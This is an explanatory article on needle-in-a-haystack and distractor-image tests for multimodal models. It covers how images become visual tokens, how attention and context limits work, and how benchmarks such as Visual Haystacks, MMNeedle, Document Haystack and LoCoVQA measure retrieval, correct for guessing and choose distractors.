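# Distractor images and needle-in-a-haystack tests for multimodal models

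## How a multimodal model reads many images, and what the haystack test asks

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. People give these models photo albums, scanned reports, long videos and series of screenshots, in which most of the images are irrelevant to any one question. A needle-in-a-haystack test measures how often a model still answers correctly despite the irrelevant images. The tester puts one relevant image among many irrelevant ones and asks a question that can be answered only from that image, then repeats the trial with more images or with the relevant image in a different position.

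A model might be given a hundred photographs and asked, "In the picture with the truck, is there a dog?" The question is modeled on one from *Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday photographs. The only photograph that shows a truck is the needle, meaning the image, or the detail in an image, that the answer depends on. The other ninety-nine are distractor images, which give no evidence for the answer. Several may well show dogs, but they are still distractors because the question is about the picture with the truck. The haystack is all hundred photographs, together with any text around them.

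A person would flick through the album until they found the truck, then look closely at that photograph. The model instead receives all hundred photographs as a single long sequence of numbers.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text, and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). Images must also be converted to vectors, usually by a second network called a vision encoder. The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, commonly 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each. It combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can also reflect the ear beside it. The model then joins the four vectors from each two by two block of patches into one longer vector, and a small further network converts that to the length the language model uses. The result is a visual token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels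 of the original picture.

The input sequence contains the first photograph's visual tokens, then the second's, and so on, usually with marker tokens separating the images. The question often comes last, as ordinary text tokens. In most designs the encoder processes each photograph separately, so the language model is the first component to combine information from different photographs.

They meet there through attention, the operation by which one token draws information from others. Each token i produces a query vector q, and each token also offers a key vector k and a value vector v. The model scores every token j up to and including i by how well its key matches the query, and turns the scores into weights:

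weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), summed over all m ≤ i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A model runs many copies of this computation in parallel in each of its dozens of layers.

Because of the condition m ≤ i, if the question comes after the album's photographs, the model computes every visual token without any information from the question, including the word "truck". It can use the question to find the right photograph only when it processes the tokens of the question and the answer.

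The denominator makes the weights add up to one, so every extra photograph takes some share unless its scores are very low. As a simplification, suppose that all tokens of the truck picture score Δ higher than all tokens of the other pictures. In an album of a hundred, the truck picture then receives a share e^Δ / (e^Δ + 99) of the weight that goes to images. To get half of that weight, it needs a Δ of ln 99, or about 4.6. It would need about 2.2 in an album of ten and 6.2 in an album of five hundred. A match that suffices among ten pictures may therefore not suffice among hundreds. But the required margin grows slowly, and training can produce margins of that size, so this arithmetic alone does not mean that a model must fail on long albums.

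### Counting tokens

The context window is the largest number of text and visual tokens that a model accepts at once. How many photographs that allows depends on what each one costs, and here a common counting rule helps. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MMLONGBENCH*, a benchmark for long multimodal inputs, count text and visual tokens together and apply the patch sizes above to every image:

- A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Merging them two by two leaves 256 visual tokens.
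- An album of 100 such photographs costs 25,600 tokens, of which the truck picture supplies one per cent.
- A window of 128K tokens, with K standing for 1,024, is 131,072 tokens. It holds 512 such photographs if there is no text at all, which agrees with the figure of about 500 images that Wang and colleagues give.

Attention compares pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the input's length. One photograph of this size has about 33,000 pairs for each attention head in each layer. The album of a hundred has about 328 million, roughly ten thousand times as many, which is a large part of why long inputs take so much computation.

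Several earlier benchmarks, including *Visual Haystacks*, report input length only as a number of images. This makes results hard to compare, because the number of tokens per image varies widely between models. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models use one token per 28 by 28 pixel square, so the 448-pixel photograph again takes 256 tokens and a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel one takes 1,296. OpenAI uses 32-pixel squares and multiplies the count by 1.2 for its current models, so the small photograph takes 236 tokens. For Gemini 3, Google's *Media resolution* page lists a token budget per image that the developer can set: about 1,120 by default, 280 at the low setting and 2,240 at the highest. A haystack of 100 images can therefore be 25,600 tokens long or well over 100,000.

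Large pictures are also scaled down before the model reads them. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reduce a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449, and older ones reduce it to 1,456 by 819. A small dog in the far background may still be visible at the larger size but not at the smaller one. If the model then answers "no", the other ninety-nine photographs did not contribute to the error.

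### How many images a request can hold

Commercial interfaces also cap the number of images directly. *Good Memory Has ECC* (Berman and Deng, 2026), a paper on evaluating the memory of multimodal models, reports maximums per request of 3,600 images for Gemini, 1,500 for OpenAI and 600 for Claude. The companies' own pages, including Google's *Image understanding*, give the same numbers in late 2026, with some exceptions. Claude models with a 200,000-token window accept only 100 images, the claude.ai website accepts 20 per message, and Google Cloud's *Image understanding* page lists a limit of 3,000 for Gemini accessed through that service.

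The token window often runs out first. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can use up to 922,000. The software vendor AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 models and about a million for the current Gemini 3 models. The last column below shows each window divided by the number of tokens that a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph uses, with no allowance for text.

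| Model | Image cap per request | Tokens per photograph | Photographs that fit the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 600 | 1,369 | about 730 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,500 | 1,229 | about 750 |
| Gemini 3 (default setting) | 3,600 | 1,120 | about 900 |

Only Claude reaches its image cap before its context window fills. To send Gemini 3 the full 3,600 images, a developer has to choose the low setting, and the images then take up about a million tokens, nearly the whole window.

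An album of several hundred photographs thus fits into any of the three, but the number of images a model accepts indicates very little about how well it will answer. In *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard for long text inputs, Mai and Attia write that "support for long inputs does not equate to strong long context capabilities".

### The text test of 2023

The same gap between what a model accepts and what it can use prompted the original test. In November 2023, Greg Kamradt published the code for *Needle In A Haystack*, a text-only test that he described as a way of "pressure testing" language models. The documentation for a later evaluation toolkit, LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, describes the same procedure: the tester places a random fact in a long text, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with many combinations of position and length.

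Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the long text, according to Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test*. The needle was an unrelated sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reprints it with its question, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" It also uses a second version set in a made-up town, Thornfield Hollow. This version is useful because a model that might already know about Dolores Park from its training can learn about Thornfield Hollow only from the text it is given.

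The test produces a grid of accuracy scores, with input length on one axis and the needle's depth on the other, from the top of the document (0%) to the bottom (100%). *LLM Context Length Testing* gives results for a GPT-4 model from late 2023 at 15 depths and 15 input lengths between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was perfect in most cells, but it began to slip in the long inputs when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down.

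Claude 2.1, from the same season, did far worse. Arize reported that it retrieved the sentence in 27% of trials overall, though it always succeeded when the needle was the first sentence and did better as the needle moved towards the end. Anthropic had acknowledged that its first long-context models sometimes missed information in the middle of a text. But it also found that ending the prompt with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised Claude 2.1's score to 98%, as Willison (2023) noted in *6th December 2023*. Anthropic's explanation was that it had trained the model not to answer from a document that offered too little support, and a stray remark about sandwiches in a pile of essays did not seem to offer enough. A model can therefore fail a haystack test even when it is able to retrieve the needle. Any single haystack score deserves some suspicion, since adding one sentence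 to the prompt can change it this much.

The best-known effect of position is called "lost in the middle", after a paper on text by Nelson Liu and colleagues. As Wu and colleagues summarize it, models such as GPT-3.5 had more trouble with information near the middle of a long input than at the beginning or end. The two grids from 2023 fit this pattern only loosely. GPT-4's weak stretch was in the upper half of the document, and Claude 2.1 was weak almost everywhere except at the edges. "The middle" is therefore a loose name for a region that varies from model to model.

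*Context Rot*, a report by the database company Chroma, notes that newer models get near-perfect scores on the text test and attributes this to the simplicity of the task, which is essentially word matching. The San Francisco question, for example, repeats most of the first half of its needle. In Chroma's own tests, 18 language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

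### The grid applied to an album

Kamradt's two axes carry over fairly easily to photographs. Depth becomes the truck picture's position in the album, say 50th of 100, and length becomes the number of photographs or, better, of tokens. But matching words no longer helps, because the word "truck" doesn't appear in the picture. The model has to connect a word in the question with a pattern in the visual tokens, then check whether the same photograph shows a dog.

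A wrong answer to the album question may come from that last step alone, for example because the dog is half hidden or the model is poor at identifying dogs. Testers therefore also run the oracle condition, in which the model gets the same question with only the images it needs, here the truck picture. The accuracy in the oracle condition minus the accuracy with the full album is the harm done by the other photographs.

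That difference should be compared with the chance level, the score that random guessing would reach, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question with balanced answers. For example, a model might score 95% on the truck picture alone and 70% on the album, a drop of 25 points. If the model either finds the answer or guesses at random, it found the answer in 90% of cases with the single picture but only 40% with the album, so it lost more than half of its ability to answer. The assumption of random guessing can fail on the album, because a model that answers from a dog in the wrong photograph is not guessing. Such errors can push accuracy below 50% when the album contains enough misleading dogs.

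## What counts as a needle: pasted text, odd frames and ordinary objects

The truck in the album is an ordinary object in an ordinary photograph. In 2024, two of the strongest models were given a hundred such photographs and did only slightly better than a coin toss on questions like the one about the dog. Other testers reported 99.8% accuracy that year on inputs of more than a million tokens, and the results differ mostly because the testers hid different kinds of needles.

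### Needles that stand out

Google's 2024 Gemini 1.5 report contains an early video example. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the testers laid the words "The secret is Needle" over one frame of a long video and asked the model for the secret. This is Kamradt's text test with the extra step of reading the words from an image. It is otherwise just as easy, because no other frame carries a sentence about a secret and the question repeats the needle's main word. Wu and colleagues compared pasted text with ordinary objects as needles in haystacks of ten images. Models that read text well handled the pasted text easily but did far worse with the objects.

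Google's demonstration also used a single needle in a single video, so *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls its result inconclusive.

Other testers insert a whole, unrelated picture into a video and ask a question about it. *LongVILA* (2024) reports 99.8% accuracy on this task across 6,000 frames, or more than a million tokens. A 32-frame baseline model failed once the input grew beyond 32 frames, so the test shows whether a model can use a long input at all. It shows little more, because it uses so few pictures. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025) used five in a three-hour video, the same five chosen for an earlier model, LongVA. *AdaptToken* (March 2026) still took its needles from the LongVA set. Moving the same five pictures through hundreds of positions produces a detailed grid of scores without testing the model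 on any other pictures.

The best-documented result of this kind comes from Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. They inserted a "semantically salient" frame, one with conspicuous content, at varying points in a long video and asked Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model in the series, a question about it. The model received one frame per second, at a resolution the testers adjusted to stay within a fixed limit on visual tokens. It answered every question correctly on videos of up to 30 minutes, or 256K tokens. On videos of about two hours, or a million tokens, it reached 99.5%, although the testers had to extend its position numbering beyond the range they had built it for. Both lengths average about 146 tokens per second of video, fewer than the 256 tokens of a 448-pixel photograph.

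A score of 99.5% shows that a model can recover information from one frame among some 7,200 others. In the simplified attention arithmetic of the previous section, the needle frame would need a margin Δ of ln 7,199, or about 8.9, to receive half of the attention weight that goes to images. A frame that resembles nothing around it may well reach that margin. A photograph of a truck among other street scenes is less likely to, because many of the other scenes also partly match the question.

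### Reading a needle and recognising one

Text needles and picture needles are easiest to compare when they sit in the same documents. *Document Haystack*, by Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues at Amazon (2025), uses 25 annual financial reports, each cut to eight lengths between 5 and 200 pages. Some pages contain an added sentence such as "The secret sport is 'basketball'", in varying colours, sizes and fonts. In a parallel set of documents, a small picture of a basketball replaces the last word. The question is "What is the secret sport in the document?", and an answer counts as correct if it contains the right word or an accepted synonym.

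The testers gave the models each page as an image. For the text needles, they also ran a version that replaced the images with text extracted by a program. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three small, fast models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o-mini could not take 200 pages in any format.

| Needle and format | Model | 5 pages | 50 pages | 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extracted | Nova Lite | 100.0 | 95.2 | 89.9 |
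| Text, extracted | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2 | 97.8 | 91.8 |
| Text, extracted | GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 98.4 | – |
| Text, page images | Nova Lite | 100.0 | 76.6 | 62.9 |
| Text, page images | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.2 | 64.0 | 51.8 |
| Text, page images | GPT-4o-mini | 96.0 | 86.1 | – |
| Picture, page images | Nova Lite | 84.0 | 52.2 | 37.0 |
| Picture, page images | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6 | 56.8 | 38.7 |
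| Picture, page images | GPT-4o-mini | 43.2 | 26.9 | – |

At 200 pages, Nova Lite scores 27 points lower and Gemini 40 points lower when the same sentence in the same report is presented as an image instead of text. The models could therefore find one odd sentence in 200 pages of text, and most of their difficulty came from the images.

Part of that trouble is that the text is hard to read. Gemini missed 17% of the text needles even in documents of only five pages, where there is little else to search through. It used 258 tokens per page, compared with 1,626 for Nova Lite, and Huybrechts and colleagues suggest that this coarser representation loses small print but keeps pictures. This would explain why Gemini trails Nova Lite on text needles at every length but slightly outperforms it on picture needles from 25 pages onwards. They add that other differences between the two models may contribute.

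The questions also get harder at 25 pages. Documents of five and ten pages contain only simple categories, such as one fruit and one sport, so a model can answer by naming the only fruit it can see. Documents of 25 pages or more also contain five numbered animals and five numbered objects, and the model has to match a picture to a label such as "animal #3". Nova Lite's drop on picture needles from 84.0% at ten pages to 61.4% at 25 therefore combines the effects of a longer document and harder questions. The set of needles stays the same from 25 pages to 200, so the further drops over that range, 24 points for Nova Lite and 29 for Gemini, are better estimates of the effect of document length.

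*Document Haystack* does not test models on the needle page alone. GPT-4o-mini named only 43% of the pictures in a five-page document, and without that test we cannot tell whether it overlooked the others or could not identify what they showed.

Models also scored higher on text needles than on image needles in an older benchmark, MM-NIAH. In *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the haystacks from OBELICS, a collection of web pages that keeps text and images in their original order. They joined pages into documents of 1,000 to 72,000 tokens, with about one image for every 2,000 text tokens and 36 images at most. A text needle is an invented statement, such as that a pirate's treasure contains a compass. For an image needle, they made a cartoon with an image generator and pasted it into one of the document's images. The model then sees four cartoons and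 must choose the one that appeared. The two retrieval tasks have about 2,800 questions each, and in other tasks the model must count needles or reason over them.

Every model that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested with both kinds of needle, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, did much worse with image needles. (GPT-4V accepted only ten images at the time, so they tested it only with text needles.) On long documents, some models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because they produced gibberish instead of answers. However, the open models' scores should be given much less weight, because the researchers used the whole document even when it was longer than any input in the models' training. InternVL-1.5, for example, had a window of 4,096 tokens, and a model like that would probably fail with any needle at 72,000 tokens.

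MM-NIAH also shows that a needle that looks out of place can still be difficult. A cartoon in a news photograph looks as out of place as a picture inserted into a film, but it fills only part of one image. The model also has to compare the cartoon with four candidates, whereas the video tests usually ask for a word or a colour.

### Ordinary objects in ordinary photographs

*Visual Haystacks*, the source of the album question, uses everyday photographs with nothing artificial added. Wu and colleagues took them from COCO, a collection in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. Each question involves two of these kinds. In the album question, the truck is the anchor, which identifies the needle photograph, and the dog is the target, which the question asks about.

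They then picked a photograph that contains the anchor and filled the haystack with photographs that do not contain it, according to COCO's labels. Some of these contain the target, so a model cannot answer by checking whether the target appears anywhere in the haystack. Half of the correct answers are "yes". To check that common sense gives no advantage, they gave a language model the questions without any images, and it scored 49%. The haystacks range from 1 photograph to 10,000. Those of up to 100 photographs have 1,000 questions, and the larger ones have 100 to save money.

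Two comparison systems help interpret the scores. The first is an object detector, a program that finds named objects in a picture. The testers give it the names of the anchor and the target, so it doesn't have to interpret the question. It searches each photograph for the anchor, picks the one with the most confident detection, and checks that photograph for the target. In the second system, one model writes a detailed caption for every photograph and a language model answers from the captions alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent on single-needle questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are the spring 2024 versions.

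| Photographs | Object detector | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| 10 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 68.2 | 62.0 |
| 20 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| 50 | 81.7 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 56.6 |
| 100 | 77.5 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 54.3 |
| 1,000 | 73.9 | – | – | – |
| 10,000 | 66.2 | – | – | – |

In the oracle condition, which uses a single photograph, Gemini scored almost as well as the detector. With a hundred photographs, its score was 31 points lower. Four open models that scored between 80% and 88% on one photograph scored between 51% and 59% on twenty. Gemini and GPT-4o returned errors on haystacks of 500 photographs or more, so only the detector and retrieval systems such as MIRAGE, which the same paper introduces, have results for the largest haystacks.

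The detector lost 13 points between 1 photograph and 100, even though it processes each photograph separately and so can't be confused by a long sequence. Each additional photograph is another chance that a bus or a van looks more like a truck than the real truck does. COCO's labels may add to the problem. If the people who marked the photographs had missed one truck in every thousand pictures, a haystack of 10,000 would contain ten extra trucks. Any system that searches with imperfect recognition loses some points this way. Gemini lost about 18 points more than the detector did.

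That excess may not come from putting all the photographs into one sequence, because a model that is worse at recognising trucks would also make more false matches as the album grows.

The caption-based system starts with a low score for a different reason. A captioner that doesn't know the question may well leave out the relevant object, such as a dog in the background. The system's score then falls slowly as photographs are added, and at twenty photographs it matched those of several open models that were given the images themselves.

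The gap in scores between odd and ordinary needles is widest for the LongVILA series. Wu and colleagues tested a LongVILA model made for 1,024 frames, and it scored 52.0% with twenty photographs, while its developers had reported 99.8% with inserted pictures across 6,000 frames. Much of this gap comes from the model's difficulty with the question itself, since it scored only 63.8% in the oracle condition, where it saw a single photograph. The developers' test with inserted pictures had not shown this weakness.

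MMNeedle, a benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues, also uses COCO photographs but describes the needle more fully. The model gets a caption that a person wrote for one of the photographs and has to report where that photograph is. Because some interfaces accepted only ten images per request in early 2024, the testers enlarged the haystack by stitching photographs into square grids. Each photograph is 256 pixels wide. Ten images hold 160 photographs in four-by-four grids or 640 in eight-by-eight grids. The model answers with the numbers of the image, row and column. An answer has "index accuracy" if the image is right and "exact accuracy" if all three numbers are. The testers ran 1,000 questions with a needle in each setting.

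The May 2024 version of GPT-4o did best. Its exact accuracy was 97.0% with 10 whole photographs, 81.8% with 40 photographs in two-by-two grids, 26.9% with 160 and 1.0% with 640. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.9% with 10 photographs to 6.1% with 160, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 66.9% to 0.4% over the same range.

Accuracy depends on the density of the grid as well as the number of photographs. GPT-4o located 81.8% of needles among 40 photographs spread over ten images, but only 19.0% among 64 photographs in a single eight by eight grid. In a dense grid the model also has to count rows and columns, and it gets no credit for exact accuracy if it finds the right photograph but reports column six instead of column seven. With 160 photographs, GPT-4o named the right image in 45.0% of cases and the right cell in 26.9%.

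Claude 3 also shrank some needles, because it reduced any image larger than 1,092 pixels. An eight by eight grid is 2,048 pixels wide, so each photograph in it ended up about 136 pixels wide. Wang, Shi and colleagues had found in preliminary trials that people had trouble recognising COCO photographs smaller than 256 pixels.

All these models are from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores don't show how current models perform. The scores are still useful for comparing kinds of needle, because several tests used the same model at around the same time.

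### What guessing contributes

Raw scores from different tests are hard to compare because their chance levels differ. Random guessing scores 50% on *Visual Haystacks* but about 0.6% (one in 160) on MMNeedle with 160 photographs.

The estimate that the previous section made for a yes-or-no test, on the assumption that a model either finds the answer or guesses, extends to any chance level. Let k be the share of questions on which it finds the answer, c the chance level and s the observed score. The model is right on all of the share k and, by luck, on a fraction c of the rest:

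s = k + (1 − k) × c

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

For GPT-4o with 100 photographs on *Visual Haystacks*, the corrected score is (0.553 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 10.5%. For the same model with 160 photographs on MMNeedle, it is (0.269 − 0.00625) / 0.99375, or 26.4%. The raw score on *Visual Haystacks* is about twice the raw score on MMNeedle, but the corrected score is less than half as high. The table applies the correction to more of GPT-4o's results from both tests.

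| Test and haystack | Chance level | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Haystacks*, 1 photograph | 50% | 82.5% | 65.1% |
| *Visual Haystacks*, 10 photographs | 50% | 68.2% | 36.3% |
| *Visual Haystacks*, 100 photographs | 50% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| MMNeedle, 10 photographs | 10% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| MMNeedle, 160 photographs in grids | 0.6% | 26.9% | 26.4% |
| MMNeedle, 640 photographs in grids | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

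The two rows with ten photographs make the clearest comparison. Both use the same model, photograph collection and haystack size, yet the corrected scores are 96.7% and 36.3%. GPT-4o's weakness at the dog question itself explains some of the gap, as it scored only 65.1% with one photograph. Adding nine more photographs still reduced its score to little more than half of that.

The needles still differ. A photograph's caption usually mentions several things in it, so a model can match on any of them, and a randomly chosen distractor is unlikely to fit them all. The word "truck" is only one clue, and the truck may be small and at the edge of the picture. *Visual Haystacks* also includes distractors that contain the target object, which can mislead a model that has not identified the image with the truck.

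The correction magnifies random error, doubling it on a test with a chance level of 50%. Wu and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 1.6 points for the scores with 100 photographs, which becomes 3.2 points after correction. Gemini's 14.8% and GPT-4o's 10.5% are then too close to rank. The formula also gives misleading scores when a model does not guess. Idefics3, another open model, scored 0.28% on a single photograph because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no" as instructed. Its corrected score would be about minus 99%, which measures how well it followed the answer format.

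### Needles that never reach the model

All these calculations assume that the model received the needle. This is often false for video, because the software selects a limited number of frames to give the model and may leave out the needle.

The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report includes an example of a natural needle, one that nobody had pasted in. Google gave two of its models a 46-minute talk about robotics and asked when robot arms were trying to fold a T-shirt, a scene that lasts one second, and what colour the shirt was. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the right colour in one of three attempts and never came close to the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right colour in all three, gave the exact time once, and was within three seconds in the other two. One scene and three attempts are weak evidence, but they suggest progress on needles that do not stand out.

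A model can find this scene only if at least one frame comes from that second. When Bai and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL with its rivals on long-video benchmarks, resource and interface limits restricted Claude Opus 4.1 to 100 frames per video, GPT-5 to 256 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 512. The robotics talk lasts 2,760 seconds, so evenly spaced frames would have a chance of catching the T-shirt of under 4% at 100 frames, about 9% at 256, about 19% at 512 and about 74% at 2,048, which was Qwen3-VL's own limit. The team acknowledged that the comparison could not be fully fair.

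In November 2026, Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues ran a test in *Factorized Context Attention* that helps distinguish needles a model missed from needles it never received. They replaced one frame of a long video with a photograph containing text and asked a question with four possible answers. They counted only the needles each model got right when first shown the photograph alone, which left 29 of 33 for InternVL3.5-2B and all 33 for Qwen3-VL-2B. Accuracy on the photograph alone, the oracle condition, is therefore 100% by construction, so every later error comes from the video around the needle or from the way the frames reach the model.

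The two models, both small and open, fit long videos into their context windows differently. InternVL3.5-2B uses 256 tokens per frame, so its 40,960-token window holds at most 158 frames. The testers gave it 144 evenly spaced frames from each video, regardless of length. Qwen3-VL-2B shrinks its frames, so it can take up to 1,024. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Frames in the video | 144 | 256 | 576 | 1,024 | 2,025 |
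|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B, 144 frames sampled | 75.9 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 62.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, frames shrunk | 93.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 |

When the video had 144 frames, InternVL3.5-2B received all of them and still missed 7 of its 29 needles, so those misses are failures of the model. Its score fell a further 17 points, or five needles, as the sample skipped the needle more and more often. Qwen3-VL-2B's score hardly declined, given that one needle is worth three points. Shrinking the frames evidently left these photographs recognizable, unlike the small print that Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to read in *Document Haystack*.

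However, InternVL's 58.6% accuracy at 2,025 frames looks oddly high. An even sample of 144 frames includes the needle in only about 7% of trials at that length, and guessing among four answers should be right in 25% of the rest. The scores fit much better if we assume that the model is right 75.9% of the time when the sample includes the needle and 60% of the time when it does not. The expected accuracies for the four longer videos are then 69%, 64%, 62% and 61%, each within three points of the observed ones.

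The model could apparently answer more than half of the questions without the needle, presumably because some answer choices were more plausible than others. Counting only needles that the model had already answered correctly makes the problem worse, because this keeps lucky guesses along with real successes. For a test like this, c in the correction should be the score with the needle removed, and 25% is far too low.

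*When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026), also from November, introduces ReliaNeedle, a test that guards against both problems. Its needles are natural clips of people doing everyday things, inserted into unrelated videos, and the model receives at least three frames from each needle. Two people checked 1,000 candidate questions and rejected 275. Of these, 197 were badly posed, 46 had a needle that shared content with the surrounding video, and 32 could be answered without the needle. The test trades length for certainty that the model had the evidence and needed it. The videos last 101 seconds on average, and the needle takes up 16% of them.

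## What makes an image a distractor

ReliaNeedle's checkers rejected some questions because the needle shared content with the surrounding video. Material that resembles the needle may contain the answer, in which case it is not a distractor. Defining a distractor as an "irrelevant picture" is therefore too loose.

An image is a distractor for a given question if it is in the input, the model does not need it, and it cannot support an answer. The third condition is stricter than the second because an image can be unnecessary and still support an answer. For example, if an album holds two photographs of the same truck with the same dog, and either one is enough to answer the question, the model does not need both, but neither is a distractor.

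Whether an image is a distractor depends on the question. A photograph of a dog on a beach is a distractor if the question is whether the picture with the truck shows a dog, but a needle if the question is whether any picture shows a dog.

### Four hard cases

A plain black image is a distractor. It takes up visual tokens but shows nothing, so testers use it as a control to separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

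A picture that looks like the needle is a distractor only if the question rules it out, and a near-duplicate usually isn't ruled out. If someone photographed the truck twice, a second apart, and the dog is in both photographs, the album has two needles. If the dog walked out of the frame in between, the album has two pictures with a truck and the question has no single right answer. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) built haystacks of lookalikes for a task in which the model must find the picture that fits a caption. It first removed every picture with exactly the same kinds of object as the needle, and every picture whose caption had a similarity of 0.9 or more to the needle's. It then used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable vectors, to find the remaining pictures most similar to the needle. For a caption about three children skateboarding in suits and ties, a picture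 of children skateboarding in T-shirts could stay.

The photograph of the dog on the beach contains the object asked about but not the one that identifies the needle. It is still a distractor, but it differs from false evidence. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tests false evidence by taking a correct text about a photograph and changing only the answer, for example from "on" to "under", so that the text is wrong about the needle itself. The beach photograph makes no claim about the needle, and a model goes wrong only if it uses that photograph to answer a question about another picture.

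Worked examples are the hardest case. Users often put labelled pictures before a question to show the model what they want, such as a photograph of a cat followed by the word "cat". If the model can already name animals, these examples are distractors, even though the user included them to help, because they don't show what is in the picture the user is asking about. But if the user has invented the labels and calls cats "blorp", the model needs the examples to learn them.

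### How testers check their distractors

The simplest check uses object labels, such as the COCO labels Wu and colleagues used. If the pictures have no labels, a model can write them. Sharma, Saxon and Wang, who introduced the LoCoVQA benchmark in *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), had GPT-4 list up to five things in each picture and picked a replacement whenever two lists overlapped. For the question "What type of plant do these fruits grow from?", the needle showed oranges on a branch, and the check caught a second picture that showed a man with oranges on a cart.

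Overlaps are possible because a list of five things can leave out a sixth, and two lists can name the same thing in different words. Sharma and colleagues found none when they inspected a sample by hand, but they expect a few remain.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, added distractors to questions from five existing benchmarks and used the strictest check each one allowed. One benchmark, CLEVR, consists of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Each scene comes with a scene graph, a complete description of its objects and their properties, so a program can exclude every scene that has the property in question. This check is exact but not available for ordinary photographs.

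For three benchmarks, Huynh and colleagues instead showed a model each candidate picture alone and asked whether the picture contained any of the objects in the question or could support an answer by itself. If the model answered yes for any picture in a set, they discarded the set and drew another, up to 15 times. Checking one picture at a time avoids the difficulty that the benchmark is meant to measure. For the fifth benchmark, MIMIC, they kept the distractors that came with it.

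This check would reject the dog on the beach, which *Visual Haystacks* allows. The difference makes sense because a question such as "Where is the beer bottle?" doesn't specify which picture it is about, so a second beer bottle anywhere in the set would give it a second answer.

Distractors can also be too easy to rule out. In CV-Bench, another of the five, 1,619 of the 2,560 questions are about an object with a coloured box drawn around it. If only the needle had a box, a model could find the needle without understanding the question. Huynh and colleagues therefore drew boxes in the same colours on the distractors. They also resized every distractor to match the needle.

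When a check fails, the model may give a correct answer about the wrong picture and lose the point. These errors become more common as the haystack grows, so they look like the effect of distraction. If each distractor has a chance ε of answering the question, the chance that a set of d distractors contains at least one such picture is

1 − (1 − ε)^d

If ε is 1%, this affects 3% of questions with three distractors, 8% with eight and 30% with 35. A check that misses one picture in a hundred could therefore account for a sizeable part of a decline in scores. A missed picture may instead support the right answer and raise the score. A very strict check makes the test easier because it removes the most confusable pictures.

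### LoCoVQA and the shape of the decline

LoCoVQA turns questions about single images into haystack questions. It covers three tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Source of the distractors |
|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | Answer a question in its own words, using outside knowledge | Other OK-VQA images |
| MMStar | Answer multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks | Other MMStar images |
| MNIST | List all the handwritten digits in the set, between one and eight | COCO photographs |

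Sharma and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on sets of 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 images. They stitched each set into one square grid, and also gave the images separately to models that accept several. In the digit task, a list with a single mistake scored zero.

Accuracy fell steeply on OK-VQA and on most parts of MMStar. Some descriptions of the benchmark call this decline exponential, but Sharma and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve, and their tables of fit statistics are for that curve. For a set of n images it has the form

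accuracy = a − b × ln(n)

where a is the accuracy with one image and b sets the steepness. On this curve, every doubling of the set costs the same number of points. An exponential curve would instead lose the same fraction of its remaining accuracy with every added image.

Accuracy falls logarithmically as images are added, so most of the loss comes early. Of the total loss between 1 image and 36, the first three distractors cause 39% and the last eleven only 10%. Half of the loss has occurred by the sixth image. The curve is a poor guide to haystacks of hundreds of images, because accuracy cannot fall below zero and the logarithmic decline must eventually end.

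The logarithmic curve fits the OK-VQA results very closely, with an r² (the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve accounts for) between 0.96 and 0.99 for every model and layout. It fits some parts of MMStar much less closely, such as the science and mathematics questions, where several models scored below chance and a few improved as the set grew. A high r² doesn't show that accuracy follows a logarithm, because with only six set sizes, other curves that fall quickly and then flatten might fit about as well.

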